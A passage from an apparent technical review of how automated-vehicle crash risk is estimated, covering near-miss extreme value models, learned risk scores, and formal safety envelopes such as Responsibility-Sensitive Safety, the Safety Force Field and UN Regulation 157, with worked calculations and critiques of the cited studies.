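The analyst takes the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) in each encounter and reverses its sign, so that larger numbers mean more danger. A TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, and a collision is 0. The analyst then keeps only the encounters above a threshold u, such as −1.5. If the threshold is high enough, the amounts by which these encounters exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The share that exceed it by more than y seconds is then (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ describes how widely the values spread, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger values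 become rarer.

After fitting σ and ξ to the data, the analyst extends the curve to the collision boundary by setting y = −u. This gives the probability that an encounter past the threshold is a crash:

R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose a camera records 100 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds in 500 hours, and the fit gives σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.1. Then R = 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. At the same rate, a full year would contain about 1,750 such encounters, so the estimate is 1.7 crashes a year.

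The result is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. With the same σ, a ξ of 0 gives about 12 crashes a year and a ξ of −0.2 gives none. With 100 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, so the data could hardly distinguish these cases. In a real fit, σ usually changes with ξ, which offsets part of the difference, but the uncertainty remains large.

If the threshold is too low, the sample includes ordinary driving, which need not follow the curve, and if it is too high, few encounters remain. Some analysts try a range of thresholds and look for the region where the fitted parameters stay roughly constant. Others avoid the threshold by dividing the recording into blocks of time and fitting a related curve to the most dangerous value in each block.

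Automated vehicles now supply data for these models. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied the block method's family of models to sensor data from Waymo vehicles, and Salah and colleagues describe similar work on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) used recordings from automated vehicles at 28 sites along one boulevard in Miami, and included near misses with kerbs and central reservations as well as with other vehicles.

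Anis and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of risky from safe cases. Their "crash occurrence risk" is the probability that TTC falls below a chosen critical value. A model could predict those moments well and still be wrong about how many of them end in a crash. The study also used automated vehicles mainly as moving sensors, so its results describe the safety of streets, not of the vehicles' driving systems.

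### Predicting crashes from simulated near misses

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compared crash rates predicted from simulated near misses with police records for 2021 to 2023. The study simulated five signal-controlled intersections in Leeds, each for five separate hours, using two kinds of virtual driver. One followed fixed rules for keeping distance and speed, and the other was a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The researchers predicted crash rates by fitting extreme value curves to the near misses from each simulation.

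Fitting each simulated hour separately and averaging the results put the learned drivers' predictions within the 95% confidence interval of the real crash rate at all five intersections. Pooling the hours before fitting put three of the five within it. The rule-based drivers produced no predictions within the interval using either method, and at four intersections their near misses were too irregular for a valid fit. However, these drivers ran with default settings, and earlier researchers who had adjusted the same rules to local traffic obtained usable predictions.

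The confidence intervals are wide, so five correct predictions out of five is weaker evidence than it may seem. An intersection with three crashes in three years has an interval from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, so two predictions that differ by a factor of ten can both count as correct. One of the pooled predictions also shows how the method can fail. When ξ is negative, the fitted curve ends at a distance of −σ/ξ past the threshold. At one intersection σ was 0.42 and ξ was −0.33, so the curve ended 1.27 seconds past a threshold of 1.5 seconds. Under this fit, TTC could never fall below 0.23 seconds and crashes were impossible, but police had recorded two at that intersection.

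The published formula for annual crashes also omits the number of encounters past the threshold. R is the probability of a crash in one such encounter, so an annual estimate has to include that number, but the formula multiplies R only by the number of observation periods in a year. If the researchers calculated their results this way, the predicted crash rates are too low and their agreement with police records is partly luck. The finding that the learned drivers produced more realistic near misses doesn't depend on this formula. The distribution of the learned drivers' TTC values was much closer to field data than that of the rule-based drivers.

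### Do crashes lie on the same curve?

All of these estimates assume that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss, so that a curve fitted to the near misses also predicts the crashes. The safety pyramid rests on the same idea, which depends on near misses and crashes sharing causes. Suppose that near misses at a junction come from attentive drivers who misjudge a gap and brake, while crashes come from drivers who are looking at their phones and never brake. The curve would then describe only the attentive drivers, and a ban on phones could halve the crashes without changing it.

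*PRISMA* (De Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) adds that an extreme value estimate may depend on the assumptions of the safety measure it uses. For example, two cars 5 m apart at equal speeds have an infinite TTC, so they never enter the sample. The estimate also does not account for later changes in how people drive. *PRISMA* nonetheless credits the method with successful predictions of crash frequency, citing work from as early as 2006. Those assumptions can therefore be good enough in some settings, but we cannot tell which ones from near-miss data alone.

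### Risk that depends on context

In *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) use extreme value theory differently, comparing the spacing between two road users with the spacing that others keep in the same situation. A gap of 10 m may be ordinary in a slow queue but very unusual on a motorway.

In their method, a statistical model first learns the usual range of spacings for each context, which includes the speeds, the direction of the other vehicle and the lengths of both. Let F be the share of encounters in that context with a smaller spacing than the current one. The probability of a conflict at intensity n is then

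C = (1 − F)ⁿ

where a conflict of intensity n happens once in n similar encounters. To rate an encounter, the researchers find the highest n for which C is still above 0.5. If only 4% of similar encounters are closer, F is 0.04 and the intensity is about 17. If only 0.1% are closer, it is about 690.

They trained the model on lane changes filmed by drones above German motorways and tested it on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car study. They treated the first three seconds of each recording as safe and the three seconds before the closest approach as dangerous. A good measure should give a warning in the dangerous period and none in the safe one.

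| Measure | Best threshold | Near-crashes detected | Recordings with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent measure | intensity 17 | 63 of 66 | 3 |
| TTC | 4.2 s | 62 of 66 | 0 |
| Required deceleration | 0.45 m/s² | 61 of 66 | 5 |

The new measure detected one more near-crash than TTC but also raised three false alarms, so it was no better overall on this test. But it worked on another continent and on recordings more than 15 years older than its training data, which suggests that drivers' sense of a normal gap is fairly stable. The test favoured TTC because most of the events were rear-end conflicts. The researchers also chose each measure's threshold using the same 66 events, which gave all the measures an advantage.

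In a second experiment, on 13,364 German lane changes, the two methods identified 750 conflicts. Both flagged 67, TTC alone flagged 18 and the new measure alone flagged 665. Part of the difference is by design, because TTC ignores vehicles that are close but not on a collision course. Nobody knows how many of the 665 were dangerous. The new measure treats unusually close spacing as risky, so it can flag a rare but safe manoeuvre and miss a common but dangerous one, such as tailgating in rush hour. Jiao and colleagues distinguish the probability of a conflict from that of a collision, and they left crashes out of the test because the crash data were less reliable.

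### Scores learned from dangerous events

In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, the same group (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM). GSSM learns normal spacing from a large amount of everyday driving data and needs no crash records.

In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use records of crashes and near-crashes to rank pairs of moments by danger. They chose rankings because it is often possible to say which of two moments was more dangerous, but not to give either an exact risk, such as 0.03. Each training run used about 10,000 pairs. A moment just before impact ranks above an earlier one in the same event, a moment from a near-crash ranks above one from ordinary driving, and a scene ranks higher after the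 researchers artificially shorten the gap or raise the closing speed.

A neural network then assigns each moment a score R. The model calculates the probability that the first moment in a pair is more dangerous than the second as 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the pairs. An extra term ties the moment of impact to a fixed high score. The scores rank moments by danger but are not claimed to correspond to particular crash probabilities.

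The researchers trained the network on 100-Car data and tested it on held-out events from that study and on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study. Each false-alarm rate below is an average over all thresholds that catch at least 90% of the dangerous events. Each warning time is the longest average warning a score could give while at least 90% of its warnings were correct.

| Score | False alarms, 100-Car | Warning time, 100-Car | False alarms, SHRP2 crashes | Warning time, SHRP2 crashes |
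|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 20% | 3.3 s | 48% | 1.8 s |
| GSSM | 17% | 3.5 s | 24% | 2.6 s |
| Network trained on pairs | 3% | 4.3 s | 14% | 6.0 s |

The SHRP2 result is some of the better evidence that near-crashes and crashes develop in similar ways. The 100-Car reconstructions contain 169 near-crashes and only 11 crashes, yet a network trained on them could separate real crashes in another study from ordinary driving. When the researchers trained the network on simulated events alone, its false-alarm rate was about 80%.

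These rates don't carry over directly to everyday use, because dangerous events are much more common in the test sets than on the road, where nearly every minute is safe. A system that gives a false alarm in 14% of safe sequences would warn a driver many times before the first real danger. Its score is more useful for choosing which recordings an engineer should watch.

### Ranking risk and measuring it

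Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, argue that near-miss measures can rank danger but cannot quantify it. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree about what values between 1 and 2.5 seconds mean. The correlation between near misses and crashes also varies with location, threshold and study design. Li, Cao and colleagues consider extreme value theory only a partial answer, because it replaces an uncertain threshold with a hard-to-check assumption about the tail of the distribution.

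The hard-braking study found that more hard braking was associated with more crashes in both states, but the coefficients relating the two differed tenfold between states. Ranking junctions by near misses may be enough to choose which one to rebuild, but comparing an automated vehicle with human drivers works only if the same number of near misses implies the same number of crashes for both.

One response is to calibrate the measure for each place, as the separate models for California and Virginia do. This works where crash records exist, and near misses still give results sooner than crashes do. It does not help with new roads or vehicles, which have no crash records yet, and those are the cases where people most want a substitute for crash counts.

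De Gelder and colleagues argue that no known method gives the true risk of a single moment. A driver either crashes or does not, and neither outcome shows whether the chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. They therefore check only whether a measure changes in the expected direction, such as rising when a gap shrinks. With enough data, though, researchers can test probabilities in groups. If a model gives each of 100,000 moments a crash probability of 1 in 1,000, about 100 should end in crashes.

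Testing how well a measure predicts crashes requires data that includes crashes, and many new measures are developed on data without any. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) introduced a score for cars following one another and evaluated it on 745,540 moments of expressway driving. The score gives a value in the 51% of following situations where the usual closeness measures are undefined. In simulations, the condition it detects led to collisions when the leading car braked. But the expressway recordings contain no crashes, so they could not show how well the score predicts real ones.

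Near-miss data can also contain a different mix of events from crash data. In the 100-Car reconstructions by Jiao and colleagues, 119 of the 169 near-crashes (70%) involved the vehicle ahead and 30 (18%) involved the vehicle behind. Of the 11 crashes, 5 involved the vehicle ahead and 6 the vehicle behind. Eleven crashes are too few for firm percentages, and the reconstructions exclude events with poor sensor data. Still, a safety programme guided by these near-crashes would concentrate on the driver's own following distance and give little attention to being hit from behind. Analysts can reduce this problem by estimating the link between near misses and crashes separately for each type of crash, if they have enough of each.

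### From human drivers to automated ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from human drivers. Tafidis and Pirdavani (2023), in *Application of surrogate safety measures in higher levels of automated vehicles*, reviewed 17 simulation studies that applied 11 surrogate safety measures to highly automated vehicles. They concluded that the measures are suitable for relative comparisons but can give false alarms, because they do not fully account for these vehicles' shorter headways and faster reactions. They also found that the measures could not be validated against historical crash records.

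The human driver in the earlier example, following at 30 m/s with a one-second reaction time, needed a gap of 30 m. An automated vehicle with the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds needs only 6 m. At a gap of 10 m, both have a time headway of a third of a second, but if the leader braked hard, the human driver would hit it and the automated vehicle would stop in time. An analyst who applied the relationship between headway and crashes in human drivers to the automated vehicle would therefore overestimate its risk.

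The opposite error, predicting too few crashes, is more dangerous. Suppose human drivers have 3 crashes and 3,000 near misses per million miles, and an automated fleet has only 300 near misses. At the human ratio of 1,000 near misses per crash, the fleet would have 0.3 crashes per million miles. But if its vehicles also hit an obstacle without braking twice per million miles because the software fails to recognise it, the true rate is 2.3 crashes. That is nearly eight times the prediction, because the near-miss count doesn't reflect these two crashes.

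The Leeds simulations contain an extreme example of this. The learned drivers had realistic near misses, and at one intersection a curve fitted to those near misses predicted 4.25 crashes a year, against 2.67 in police records. But in the simulation itself the same drivers crashed 27 times there in five simulated hours, which is equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year. At three of the other four intersections they did not crash at all. Liu, Prato and Markkula attribute the mismatch between near misses and crashes to the training data, which contained many near misses and hardly any crashes. These drivers were built to simulate traffic, not to control a car, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems. But they show that software can copy human behaviour in near misses and still crash far more often than those near misses predict.

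De Gelder and colleagues offer one way to avoid relying on human behaviour. Their method starts from the current situation, uses recorded traffic to generate many ways the next few seconds could unfold, and simulates the ego vehicle's response to each. The estimated risk is the share of these futures that end in a crash, weighted by their likelihood. The simulated driver can be a model of a person or of a particular automated driving system, so the estimate can include the system's actual reaction time. However, the estimate will miss crashes caused by perception failures, like those in the example above, unless the model of the system reproduces those failures.

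A more direct solution is to repeat the frequency test on automated vehicles. Fleets were once too small for this, but Waymo's reported mileage and injury-crash rate now imply about 180 injury crashes. With matching near-miss counts, researchers could check whether the cities and software versions with more near misses also have more crashes. They would have to repeat the check after major software changes, because an update can remove the cause of many near misses without removing the cause of the crashes.

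## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and other formal safety envelopes

Near-miss measures have to be validated against crash records, and a new vehicle has none. Some engineers therefore use mechanics to calculate how much room a vehicle needs. A safety envelope is the set of positions and speeds from which a stated manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, will avoid a collision if certain assumptions hold. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built from safe distances and prescribed responses.

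### The following distance, term by term

When one car follows another in a single lane, the RSS distance is the smallest gap that prevents contact in the worst case. In that case, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the follower is speeding up, and the follower takes a moment to react.

During the response time ρ, the follower covers v_r × ρ at its current speed v_r. If it also accelerates at a rate a, it covers another ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b and needs (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The leader keeps moving too. From a speed of v_f, with braking of at most B, it travels v_f²/(2B) before it stops, and the follower can use that distance as well. The safe distance is therefore

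d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and the leader may brake at 8 m/s². If the follower is assumed to brake at 4 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If it is assumed to brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 40.3 m and the total to 36.3 m. Changing only this assumption therefore reclassifies a gap of 40 m, or two seconds at this speed, from unsafe to safe.

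Researchers disagree about what b stands for. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) defines it as the least braking the follower can be relied on to achieve. Two developers could therefore enter very different numbers for the same car, depending on whether they chose a limit for passenger comfort or used what the tyres and brakes can do.

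The other parameters matter too. Hasuo quotes a set of values with the same accelerations as in the 56.5 m case but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which gives 34.1 m. At 30 m/s, the parameters from the 56.5 m case give 103 m. That is a headway of 3.4 seconds, nearly twice the 1.8 seconds that Germany recommends.

RSS relies on existing mechanics. PICUD is the gap left after both cars brake to a standstill. If the follower doesn't accelerate and both cars brake equally hard, the RSS distance is the initial gap at which PICUD equals zero. Like PICUD, RSS detects close following at equal speeds, which time-to-collision (TTC) misses. RSS adds rules for what each driver must do once the gap is too small.

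### The proper response

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous from the moment the gap falls below the safe distance. For the next ρ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The leader's only duty is not to brake harder than B. They call these duties the "proper response".

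The proof that the follower never hits the leader works by induction over time. The follower has hit nobody before it sets off, and it may set off only when the gap is safe. If the gap then stays safe, no collision can happen, because two cars cannot touch without first coming too close. Otherwise, the gap must shrink to the safe distance before it becomes too small. That distance is exactly enough for the proper response, begun at that instant, to prevent a collision even if the leader brakes as hard as allowed. The follower therefore avoids contact until the gap is safe again or it has stopped and must wait for a safe gap. The same argument applies from the next safe moment, and repeating it covers the whole journey.

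This turns a question about the future into a check that a computer can make from current speeds and distances. The vehicle makes the check separately for each car around it and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the duties so that these limits never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at once.

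### Sideways distance and the five rules

The lateral rule applies the same calculation to sideways movement. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways until their sideways speed is zero. If neither car is moving away from the other, each covers vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b), where v, a and b are now sideways values. The safe lateral distance is the sum of these two distances plus a small margin μ, because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

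With a response time of 1 second, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², two cars that hold their lanes need 0.25 m between them, plus the margin. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.03 m plus the margin.

A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too small. Two cars side by side on a motorway are much too close lengthwise, but they are safe as long as they have enough room sideways. The distance that became unsafe last determines the response. If a car in the next lane cuts in just ahead of the ego vehicle, the lengthwise distance was already too small and the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the driver cutting in must stop moving sideways. If a car instead gets too close to the car ahead, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, so the car behind must brake.

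These definitions are part of an attempt to put five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

Under the third rule, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. Under the fourth, the vehicle must allow for the possibility that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at up to some reasonable speed. Without that speed limit, no car could ever pull out of a side street beside a tall building, because the building might always be hiding a fast enough approaching car. The fifth rule requires the ego vehicle to swerve or brake when somebody else has broken the rules, if it can avoid the collision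 that way while still meeting its duties to everyone else.

Safe distances also apply to pedestrians. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², someone standing in a residential street might move 50 cm before stopping. For a person running at 10 km/h, the paper gives about 15 m with the same parameters, but the formula gives about 5 m.

### What the proof covers

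No driver can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot escape if the cars around it close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore prove instead that the ego vehicle will not cause a crash if it knows the positions and speeds of other road users, responds within ρ and achieves braking of b, and if the others stay within their assumed limits. They also show that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules.

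Neither result gives a crash rate. A vehicle that complied perfectly could still be in many crashes if the drivers around it did not, and the proof contains no information about how often those drivers would fail to comply.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the RSS following distance with KeYmaera X, a computer program for proving statements about moving machines. They proved that keeping this distance prevents a collision, and that any shorter gap can end in a crash if both cars behave in the worst way the model allows. They proved the same for two cars approaching head-on, where both must brake. The proofs do not cover sideways movement, and the model leaves out tyre friction.

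Strauss and Mitsch also generated monitors that compare a simulated car's behavior with the proved model. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that point, when braking could still have prevented the collision that followed.

Proving that a complete driving system obeys RSS is much harder. Hasuo notes that the planner may contain machine-learned parts that are hard to verify, and that each type of encounter needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo's practical alternative is to let the complex planner drive while a simple module monitors the safe distances. When a safe distance is about to be violated, the module switches control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. The proof then has to cover only the module and this controller. However, the planner drives without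 this protection in encounters for which nobody has written a rule.

### A collision halfway through braking

The RSS formula compares the positions where the two cars would stop. Koopman, Osyk and Weast, whose work Intel funded while it owned Mobileye, noticed that the cars can collide before stopping even if those positions are safe.

The formula gives too short a safe distance for a follower at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² behind a leader at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², with no response delay. The follower needs 56.25 m to stop and the leader needs 50 m, so the formula gives 6.25 m. But the follower gains on the leader until their speeds are equal, which takes 2.5 seconds because the follower starts 10 m/s faster and brakes 4 m/s² harder. By then the follower has covered 50 m and the leader 37.5 m, so the follower needs a gap of 12.5 m.

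With a gap of 6.25 m, the cars collide after 0.73 seconds, at a closing speed of about 25 km/h. If the collision is left out of the calculation, the follower passes through the leader, falls back behind it and stops just touching its bumper.

The original proof excludes this case because it assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Under that assumption, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. But the assumption appears only in the middle of the proof, not in the definition of the safe distance or the statement of the formula. Hasuo calls it "crucial", and Strauss and Mitsch build it into their model. Someone using the formula could easily violate the assumption, for instance by entering stronger braking for an automated car than for the lorry ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher value of b for automated cars.

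Koopman and colleagues add a second distance for such cases. Let u be the closing speed at the end of the response time:

u = (v_r − v_f) + (a + B)ρ

Their equations for the distance needed to avoid contact during braking then reduce to

d_mid = (v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + u²/(2(b − B))

The first two terms are the distance the follower gains during the response time, and the last is the distance it gains after that, until the speeds are equal. The corrected safe distance is the larger of d_min and d_mid if u is positive and b is greater than B, and d_min otherwise. In the example, d_mid is 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m.

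The correction also needs the condition that the follower would stop before the leader. If the leader is already stationary and the other values stay the same, the follower needs 56.25 m to stop, but d_mid is 112.5 m because the equation treats the leader as accelerating backwards. A car that used the equation as published would therefore be too cautious, keeping twice the necessary distance from a stationary queue.

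### Ice, slopes and unknown brakes

Even a correct formula needs correct inputs, and how hard a car can brake depends on the slope, the road surface and any bend, as well as on its brakes. On a downhill slope at angle θ, the maximum deceleration is g(μ cos θ − sin θ), where μ here is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². On a 10% slope with a μ of 0.7, that is 5.9 m/s², compared with 6.9 m/s² on the flat. On the same slope covered in ice, with a μ of 0.1, it is zero, so the car cannot slow down. Turning also uses grip. A car with 7 m/s² of grip that takes a bend of 100 m radius at 20 m/s uses 4 m/s² to turn, which leaves 5.7 m/s² for braking.

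The leader's braking ability is also uncertain. Koopman and colleagues point out that few cars can brake harder than 1 g, but better tyres, modified brakes and the strength of the driver's leg can all affect how hard a car brakes. The follower's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared strip while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

Sensors add further errors. In the example with a safe distance of 56.5 m, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated distance by 2.6 m. The guarantee applies to the true values, but the vehicle has only estimates. Filtering the measurements makes large errors rarer but cannot exclude them.

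A developer could assume the worst about all of this, but nobody would want to use the result. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. These are some of their values, in metres:

| Leader's braking | Follower: 0.05–0.1 g | Follower: 0.3–0.4 g | Follower: 0.6–1 g | Follower: over 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
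| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.7–1 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

The largest value is more than 500 times the smallest. The bottom row sets no upper limit on the leader's braking, so its values assume a leader that stops instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A higher B covers more of what leaders might do, but as B grows without limit, the follower has to treat every moving car as if it were standing still. Doing so in the 56.5 m example would raise the safe distance to 81.5 m.

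*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenarios, replaces the RSS distances with the physical minimum for cars that react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two equally capable cars at the same speed, that minimum is zero. The 56.5 m RSS distance therefore comes entirely from allowances for slow reactions, acceleration and gentler braking, so a car that keeps a shorter distance isn't necessarily about to crash.

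Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow domains, such as flat dry motorway or steep road with possible ice. Each domain has its own limits on friction and braking, and the developer proves what distance is safe within those limits. Probability is then used only to decide which domain the vehicle is in. A frost forecast could make the vehicle switch to the icy domain before it reaches a bridge, and a ball rolling into the street could make it switch to a domain where a child may follow. A developer could begin with very cautious driving everywhere, for example below 20 km/h, and add faster domains one by one.

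This makes normal driving possible on good roads, but the vehicle's safety now depends on the software recognising the domain correctly. If it chooses a dry-road domain with a safe distance of 40.5 m and the follower is in fact on ice, the proof doesn't apply, because it assumes a dry road. The approach works best where conditions are easy to observe and change slowly. Black ice is hard to observe, and a patch of it can change the grip suddenly halfway through a braking manoeuvre, so the vehicle has to enter the cautious domain before it has detected any ice.

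Researchers are still working on how a vehicle should choose its RSS parameters. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to adapt the safety envelope to the surroundings. The paper cites earlier work in which adapting the parameters preserved safety as conditions changed. But if the model misclassifies a wet road as dry, the envelope shrinks when the car needs more room.

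### Responsibility or avoidance

RSS defines safe driving by responsibility for crashes. A driver is responsible if they failed to respond properly, and a vehicle that always responds properly is never responsible. One could instead define safety as avoiding crashes, whoever causes them, which is what the crash rates for Waymo and human drivers measure.

A driver boxed in on the motorway can't avoid every crash, so a usable safety rule has to divide responsibility for avoiding crashes among the people on the road. Drivers already rely on such a division when they pass green lights at speed, because they expect cross traffic to stop. Hasuo adds that manufacturers may hold back from selling automated cars because they don't know which crashes they will have to pay for. If a rule assigned each crash to whoever broke it, manufacturers would know this in advance, but only if courts accepted the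 rule.

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) object that RSS checks the ego vehicle against one other car at a time and ignores how the ego vehicle affects interactions among other cars. Under RSS, a driver who brakes repeatedly has done nothing wrong, even if this makes the car behind brake as well and a third car eventually runs into the second.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas support the objection with a formal logic of obligations. In this logic, an agent brings about an outcome ("sees to it") if its action guarantees the outcome and it could have prevented it. They interpret RSS as allowing a car not to refrain from bringing about a crash between two other cars. Not refraining from something is equivalent in the logic to doing it, so RSS would allow the car to bring about the crash.

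The formal result is narrower than the example, because repeated braking makes a crash between other vehicles more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A defender of RSS can also reply that the third driver was following too closely. That reply works for assigning blame, but for reducing injuries it matters more that many human drivers do follow too closely, and that an automated car could brake more smoothly to allow for them.

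RSS also permits crashes for which nobody is responsible. Suppose an automated car follows another at 30 m/s and at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the automated car hits that vehicle. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 45 m even when braking at 10 m/s², and drivers on busy motorways often leave a smaller gap. The automated car is not responsible under RSS, which allows it to assume that the driver in front would have kept a safe distance from anything ahead. The driver who swerved broke the rules but took no part in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a crash has no clear culprit.

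The leader also has a duty not to brake harder than B, because the driver behind relies on that limit. If B is 8 m/s² and a child runs into the road, a leader who brakes at 9 m/s² to save the child has broken the rule and could be responsible for being hit from behind. Raising B to 10 m/s² would largely remove the problem but would add 5 m to the following distance in the 56.5 m example.

The fifth rule brings the two definitions closer together, since it requires a vehicle to avoid crashes that others are about to cause. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left this rule out of their analysis because they found its wording too vague to formalise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give it a mathematical form, but that version applies only to crashes involving the ego vehicle, so it would not prevent the pile-up behind the driver who keeps braking. A vehicle with the right of way can also still be in crashes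 that a more careful driver would have avoided.

### IEEE 2846, Nvidia and UN Regulation 157

RSS leaves open who should set its parameters, though its inventors wanted regulators to do it. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, covers part of the task by listing what a developer must assume about other road users in a set of common situations. For example, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for a car ahead, and a maximum acceleration, minimum braking rate and maximum response time for a car behind. According to a presentation by IEEE (2022), these limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

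The standard requires limits but does not set their values. The presentation cites a German regulation that allows developers to assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². It also lists published pedestrian speeds, which range from averages of about 1.5 m/s at crossings to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running, about as fast as the world's best sprinters. Assuming the maximum would force a vehicle to drive very slowly past every pavement, but the averages are too low to account for a running child.

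The presentation calls IEEE 2846 the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk, but IEEE's working group says in its official description that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee overall safety. A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and checking the values.

Nvidia's Safety Force Field is an alternative envelope. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) assigns each road user a safety procedure, which for a car usually means braking firmly and following the road. A car's claimed set is every place it could occupy, at each future instant, if it braked at any rate between the one its procedure requires and the hardest possible. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must start their procedures or do something at least as good.

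The proof is by contradiction. A claimed set does not grow while the vehicle that claimed it carries out the safety procedure. If every vehicle starts the procedure before any sets overlap, the sets cannot overlap later, so the vehicles inside them cannot collide. As with RSS, the method guarantees only that the vehicle itself will not contribute to an unsafe situation. But it compares positions at every instant, so it would detect the collision halfway through braking that the RSS formula misses.

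Nistér and colleagues also criticise envelopes that check lengthwise and sideways distances separately, as RSS does. In a traffic jam, a driver often has to edge diagonally into the next lane before there is enough room in either direction. With the parameters from the 56.5 m example, two cars moving at 1 m/s need 3.1 m between them lengthwise, which is more than many drivers leave in a jam. The basic theory of the Safety Force Field handles this more easily, partly because it leaves out reaction time. A practical version has to allow for it, and NVIDIA's in-car software adds margins for reaction time, delays and imperfect components. NVIDIA therefore has to decide how much room is enough, as does anyone setting the RSS parameters.

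UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems, comes closer to defining safety as avoiding collisions. The amended text, reproduced by MarkLines, requires the system to "manage all situations including failures". The original version, available on the legal database Lexploria, sets a minimum following distance for each speed, which is 26.7 m at 60 km/h. RSS gives 43.9 m at that speed if the response time is 1 second and the follower brakes at 4 m/s², and 25 m if the response time is 0.3 seconds.

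For situations without a specific rule, the regulation requires the system to limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. Its annex describes two computer models of such a driver, which testers use to judge whether a human could have prevented a given crash. The original text also sets a specific duty to avoid colliding with a car that cuts in, but this duty applies only if, among other conditions, the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

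The regulation and RSS can therefore lead to different judgments of the same crash. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is at fault, but the automated vehicle must still avoid the crash if it can. The regulation's driver models require only what a careful human could have done. An automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds might hit the other car despite having had time to stop, and still meet the benchmark because a human would have hit it too.

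### Violation counts and margins

Engineers also use these envelopes to score driving. SAE J3237, a document on safety metrics for automated driving, defines measures based on a safety envelope. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes RSS-derived thresholds as one way to implement them. The simplest score is the number of times a vehicle comes closer than the safe distance.

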